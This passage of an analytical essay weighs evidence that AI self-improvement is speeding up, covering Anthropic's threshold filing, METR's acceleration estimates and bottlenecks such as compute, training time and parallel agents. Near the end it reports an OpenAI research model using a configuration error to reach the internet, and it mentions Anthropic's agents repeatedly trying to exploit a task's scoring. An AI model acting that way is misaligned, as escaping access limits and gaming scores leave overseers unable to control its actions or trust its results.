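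Anthropic's position changed within weeks. On 6 November, Cotra reported that Anthropic had written in its registration statement for selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez later reported that, in its latest filing, Anthropic says it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects of its next models. The policy lets the company take expectations into account, so it can reach this conclusion even if its measured factor is still slightly below 2. Anthropic is evaluating the implications but hasn't announced what it will do. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

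Rodriguez's account is second-hand, but such a declaration would be important evidence. It would mean that Anthropic, which has seen everything it redacted, accepts both that progress has roughly doubled and that AI is a plausible cause. It wouldn't be independent evidence, because METR and Anthropic used much of the same data. Anthropic also has mixed incentives. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes self-improving AI as the core of the company's business plan, so investors may welcome news that its research is speeding up. But crossing the threshold exposes the company to burdensome commitments.

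### What a doubled pace means for a seven-month doubling time

If a fixed number of index points corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, doubling the yearly gain in points halves the doubling time. The next table applies several acceleration factors to the seven-month doubling time of Ray's Law and to the roughly four-month doubling time that METR's data have suggested since 2024.

| Acceleration factor | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | Doubling time, starting from 4 months |
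|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgement) | 5.4 months | 3.1 months |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 5 months | 2.9 months |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 3.7 months | 2.1 months |
| 3 (high end of METR's judgement) | 2.3 months | 1.3 months |

AI does not explain why the doubling time has halved, because time horizons were already doubling about every four months in 2024 and 2025, before the acceleration at Anthropic began. Ray's Law sped up by a factor of 1.9 gives 3.7 months, almost exactly the 3.6 months reported for METR's November task set, but METR measured the 1.9 against roughly the 2024–2025 period. The four-month column is therefore the better comparison, which gives a predicted doubling time of about two months.

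Anthropic's released models provide only weak evidence of acceleration. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled about every four months. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, it grew from 293 minutes to at least 16 hours, doubling every three months or less. That suggests growth became at least 1.3 times as fast. But the low end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours, and at that value growth would not have accelerated.

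A recent change at one company might not show up in the industry-wide figure of 3.6 months, because that figure covers several developers and may include models from before October 2025. The relationship between index points and time horizons may also have changed. For now, the measurement that Ray's Law probably came from doesn't clearly show the acceleration seen in Anthropic's index.

A fairly weak loop would also double the pace of progress. In the growth model, a loop of strength 0.6 eventually makes software efficiency grow 2.5 times as fast as it would without help from AI, because 1 / (1 − 0.6) is 2.5. By Cotra's arithmetic, an increase of about that size is enough to double overall progress. A strength of 0.6 is well below 1, the threshold at which a loop can sustain itself. A loop above the threshold would pass through the same doubling on its way to much faster growth, so the two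 cases could look the same after one year.

Cotra's point about harder ideas makes the year more informative, because the effect of a one-off improvement in tools would have begun to wear off. If Anthropic really kept up twice its old pace for a year without faster growth in compute, AI's contribution probably increased during the year. That would be evidence that the loop works, but it wouldn't show how strong the loop is.

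METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR also can't rule out that progress will get much faster within six months, according to Rodriguez.

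Cotra describes how this acceleration could continue, much as in Yudkowsky's example, until two years of progress take only six weeks. She writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Both calculations assume that each gain in capability speeds up research enough to bring the next gain sooner. METR's result doesn't establish this, because it gives only one acceleration factor for one year.

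Testing whether the loop can sustain itself would require a period in which capabilities kept accelerating while Anthropic's spending and staff stayed level. Its spending isn't about to level off. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the company's 10 November filing disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion of the total due in the year to September 2027.

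## What could slow the self-improvement loop

The best-supported limit on the self-improvement loop is its need for ever more computing power. The time horizon grew while companies were rapidly adding chips, and nobody has seen it keep growing without that expansion. Other limits could matter just as much once AI does most of the research, but the evidence for them is weaker or mixed.

The argument for Ray's Law rests on the unstated premise that the gains from agents and automated experiments outpace the rising difficulty of further progress. Each limit affects whether that premise holds.

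### Chips to test ideas on

A company can run as many copies of an agent as its chips allow, but the agents also need chips to test their ideas. Running more copies leaves fewer chips for experiments, because a chip can't do both at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues list the chips needed for running agents, for experiments, and for training as possible bottlenecks.

How much a shortage of compute would slow the loop depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. If careful researchers can find the right design after three tests instead of thirty, labour and compute are substitutes. They are complements if every idea needs the same compute-heavy test, no matter how skilled the researcher is. Extra researchers would then have to wait for chips.

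Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula:

research effort = (γ · compute^ρ + (1 − γ) · labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The next table shows how much research effort grows when labour is multiplied and compute stays fixed, with equal weight on both.

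| Labour | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.8× | 1× |
| 100× | 35× | 10× | 2× | 1× |
| 1,000× | 330× | 32× | 2× | 1× |

If the stock of chips is fixed, the effect of adding researchers depends on how easily they can substitute for compute, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0.5, even a million times as many researchers could at most double the research effort, but the fixed stock hardly limits them when σ is 2.58.

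Now suppose that AI can do everything human researchers do. Whitfill and Wu work out when software progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Translated into the growth model's terms:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1. With equal weights, r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves.

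Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

Eth and Davidson halved their range for r to allow for fixed hardware. Equal weights would also halve it if σ were 1, so their range already allows for a moderate dependence on chips, but not for a σ well below 1.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how much compute and staff OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek paid for between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If companies respond by buying far more compute per employee, the two are good substitutes. This approach gives a σ of 2.58, so the ratio of compute to staff rises by about 2.6% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

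But as models grow, a useful experiment takes more hours of computing. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured computing by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. With this measure, they estimate σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional experiments.

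So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions, but the pessimistic one rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed, from one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation they fit, which helps explain why the fit looks almost perfect.

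The pessimistic unit may still be the right one, depending on how much a company can learn from small experiments. In their paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and automated researchers could design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run, and stop each run once they had the result they needed. They could also work more on prompting and on the software around a model, which need few large runs.

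In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that spends its efficiency gains on more capable AI also needs larger experiments, so it can run no more of them than before. Learning from experiments a thousandth the size would let it run a thousand times as many, but that gain comes only once. To keep increasing the number of experiments, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs.

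Anthropic's project on whether weak models can supervise strong ones offers a discouraging example. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the nine Claude agents worked on models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic applied the agents' best method to Claude Sonnet 4, the result improved by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points. Anthropic suspects that the cause may be how the larger model expresses preferences, and it tried only one simple scoring method. This single failure shows why companies pay for large experiments, though it doesn't show that small ones are useless.

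Naam (2026) notes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens. A shortage of chips for experiments could explain this pattern, but so could agents spending most of their tokens on other work. The number of experiments also doesn't measure whether they got larger or better.

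Later theory hasn't settled whether limits on compute would slow the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but deliberately leaves out limits on experiment and training compute. METR saw no sign that either limit would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this.

### Growth in training compute

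METR's seven-month trend comes from a period when the compute used to train leading models grew about four- to fivefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen to the time horizon if that growth slowed.

In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, so they depend on compute as well. Once the growth rates have settled, the result is:

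horizon growth = s × (training compute growth + r × experiment compute growth)

Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%, and r is the return to research. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving it would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months.

That makes software progress look much less independent of compute than it does in most arguments for self-improvement. When r is 1, half the growth comes from better algorithms, but algorithms would improve more slowly if experiment compute stopped growing.

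OpenAI's history fits the model. Between 2018 and 2025, its research and training compute and the horizons of its models both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. This correlation doesn't prove that more compute caused the longer horizons, so Whitfill and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods are nearly the same but compute varies by about four orders of magnitude.

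On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a fairly straight line that levelled off slightly for the largest models. One common slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had divided the compute between model size and data. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the test decisive.

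It is good evidence that training compute lengthens the horizon, but it doesn't show whether researchers need growing compute to find better algorithms, which is the part of the model that matters most for the self-improvement loop.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast a horizon of one working month in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend would suggest. At an 80% success rate, the delay grows to seven years because the horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

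These dates already look too late for the 50% horizon, because the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the horizon will reach one working month in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would still affect progress on longer tasks and at higher success rates.

The larger objection is that the model can't test whether AI researchers could make up for missing chips. It treats compute as the only input to research, so it assumes they can't. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour as a second input, with σ equal to 1. To illustrate, we can set r to 1, weight labour and compute equally in research, and assume both have been growing fivefold a year while the horizon doubled every seven months.

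| Growth in compute | Doubling time if labour still grows 5× a year | Labour growth needed to keep seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 7 months | 5× a year |
| 2.2× a year (half the growth rate) | 11.2 months | 56× a year |
| None | 28 months | 625× a year |

Labour here means useful research work, including work by AI. Growth of 56-fold a year sounds impossible for human labour but less so for agents' labour, given how fast OpenAI's token use has risen. But the amount of useful work per token can vary, and the modest rise in experiments suggests most of the extra tokens achieved rather little.

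Recent progress at Anthropic also counts against strict proportionality. METR concluded that the company's AI models had begun to improve about twice as fast, even though their training compute wasn't growing any faster. Compute for experiments could have grown faster, so this doesn't refute the proportional model, but it is a better fit for the version that includes labour. In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with more work on algorithms making up part of the loss. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, roughly the figure now reported for GPT-6 Astra.

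Money will limit the growth of compute if nothing else does. If Anthropic's compute grew fivefold a year, with spending tripling and better chips providing the rest, its $70.7 billion bill for the year to September 2027 would reach about $1.9 trillion three years later. New chip factories, data centres and power plants also take years to build, so a company can't immediately turn a larger budget into compute. Signed contracts make a sudden stop before 2028 less likely, but they can't sustain fivefold growth for long.

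### The time it takes to train a model

An idea for a better model doesn't improve AI capability until someone builds a model that uses it. Pretraining the strongest systems can take months in a large data centre. Agents that think faster don't shorten this wait, so it could limit how often the loop repeats even if chips are plentiful.

Training time is a much bigger obstacle to exceeding the pace of Ray's Law than to maintaining it. If each generation takes two months to train and starts when the previous one finishes, the horizon will double every seven months if each generation extends it by only 22%. For the horizon to double every two months, each generation would have to double it.

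Eth and Davidson answer that training runs can get shorter. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could make its next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. Faster progress would encourage shorter runs, since a model that took months to train might be out of date by the time it was finished.

If the first training run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. No company will train infinitely many models, and as Ord's point about generation time implies, runs would stop getting shorter once they reached the shortest useful length.

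Shorter training runs also produce less capable models, other things being equal. With the same chips and software, cutting a run to a third of its length cuts its compute to a third. Under Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, that lowers the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 7 points, or half a year of recent progress. Eth and Davidson accept that using efficiency gains to shorten runs would weaken the acceleration, and that it might not be possible to keep r above 1 while runs keep getting shorter.

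But companies can make some improvements without repeating the whole process, by training an existing model further with reinforcement learning or improving the software around it. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models within a few months of one another, but some of the training runs may have overlapped, in which case the later models couldn't have benefited fully from the earlier ones.

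Davidson estimated with a simple model that the need to retrain would make the time from full automation to superhuman AI one to three times as long. On his assumptions, this delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it.

### More agents in parallel

Doubling the workers and machines in a factory should at least double its output, because the company can build a copy next door. The same isn't true of research, because a second team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing.

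*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives two reasons why only a limited number of AI researchers could be useful at any one time. Some steps have to wait for earlier ones, as when a researcher needs one result to decide what to test next. Large groups also have to divide the work, avoid repeating it and combine what they find.

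In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up progress, and this ceiling rises as coordination tools improve. If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making that rate keep rising.

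The last case would be quite compatible with Ray's Law, or with a faster version of it.

Unlike new human researchers, new copies of an AI researcher start with everything the original knows and can share their records instantly, which could raise the ceiling a lot at once. But copies also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks the effect of such limits has barely been studied.

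Naam thinks the available evidence is already discouraging. He argues that extra agents mostly help solve a problem sooner rather than solve a harder one. On hard problems, he finds that the total gain grows at best logarithmically with the number of agents, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds no more than going from 10 to 100. In some experiments, the added gains shrink faster than that or stop.

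Models that predict an explosion assume that adding research labour speeds up progress much more. Naam notes that in Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 show both of Naam's effects. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the biggest improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time.

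So the larger group was faster but didn't get further. That supports Naam, but it may weaken the self-improvement argument less than he suggests, because the growth model describes the speed of progress. Its exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as economists' estimates for human teams. At those values, doubling the speed takes 2.7 to 4 times as many agents. If λ is the same for agents as for people, this result is no reason to lower estimates of r from past human research.

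They would have to come down if λ falls as groups grow, which logarithmic gains imply. The experiments don't yet show what happens at the relevant scale. Naam extends his curves to a billion agents, but the largest group in Anthropic's comparison had 100.

OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. That is around a century of work for one agent. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's public discussion of this research, gives cooperation among the agents less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model most of it. He has no evidence that the project needed 10,000 agents, and 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hasn't tested this because such runs are expensive.

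The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests of four models on multi-step reasoning problems. With equal compute, a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team, probably because each handover between agents loses information. Teams did better when the researchers deliberately corrupted the input text.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley, tested teams of identical agents that shared a workspace without assigned roles or a leader. The teams solved games that agents working separately rarely or never solved, and the benefit carried over to longer research problems. It seems to come from sharing progress that the agents can check. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where partial solutions are hard to judge, two communicating agents did no better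 than two separate attempts.

The Stanford models had no reported training in teamwork, which may also have held them back. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop relying on elaborate prompts to make agents cooperate. Brown says OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them messaging tools. Results from older models may therefore understate what larger groups of agents can do.

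Gains on fixed test problems also may not predict gains in research. A test problem has a best possible answer, so a large group of agents eventually runs out of things to improve, whereas agents in a research programme that can't help with one open question can move to another. The curves on fixed problems could therefore be too pessimistic.

Estimates based on test problems could also be too optimistic, because those problems come with a score and much of AI research doesn't. The best method from Anthropic's nine agents closed 94% of the performance gap on a new mathematics task but only 47% on a coding one, and the agents repeatedly tried to exploit the scoring.

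The disagreement is mainly about what AI progress consists of. If it is mostly thousands of small improvements that agents can check, finding them sooner speeds up development of the next model even if no agent gets cleverer. Brown doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up of AI research soon, but he doesn't rule out threefold. Naam expects a self-sustaining loop to need new concepts, and he sees little sign that more copies of the same model will find them. Trammell proposes an experiment that would help decide this, in which researchers give different-sized groups of agents the same task, such as training NanoGPT faster, and the same amount of time. They would then look for the group size at which extra agents begin to repeat one another's work.

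### Decisions to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in August and September 2026 after safety incidents. In OpenAI's September incident, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic did not stop altogether, since it finished training another model in September or October.

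Pauses of this length hardly affect a doubling time. If all progress had stopped for 11 days, the horizon would have been about 4% shorter at the pace of Ray's Law, and about 7% shorter at 3.6 months per doubling. The new restrictions may slow progress more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access for this training, and agents that can't look things up will probably be less useful for some research.

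OpenAI has since released new models, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. It has also proposed that companies track the pace of progress by measuring how well their models predict text. If companies or governments ever agreed on a maximum pace, the trend would reflect that agreement as much as what the technology allowed.

### Which limits have the strongest evidence

Dependence on growing compute is the best-supported reason the loop could slow. It has a clear mechanism, backed by years of data and a direct test within two model families. It is still uncertain how much AI labour could make up for slower compute growth.

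The loop could also slow because each extra agent working in parallel adds less than the one before. Several experiments have found this, including METR's work with NanoGPT, but mostly with small groups of agents and on problems where solutions can be scored. There is good evidence that the gains diminish, but only weak evidence that this would stop the loop.

A shortage of compute for experiments could slow the loop more than either of the first two obstacles. If research labor is a poor substitute for compute (σ well below 1), progress could hardly accelerate at all on a fixed supply of chips. This obstacle ranks third because the main estimates of σ contradict each other and rest on 27 rough observations. Limits on training data also depend heavily on the field, and are weakest where software can check the results.

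Training time certainly slows the loop, but available estimates suggest that it does so by a factor of a few at most, and companies have several ways to reduce the delay. Deliberate slowing is the hardest factor to rank. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will stop training when something goes wrong, but 11 days is too short to show much about whether they would accept a slowdown long enough to change the trend.
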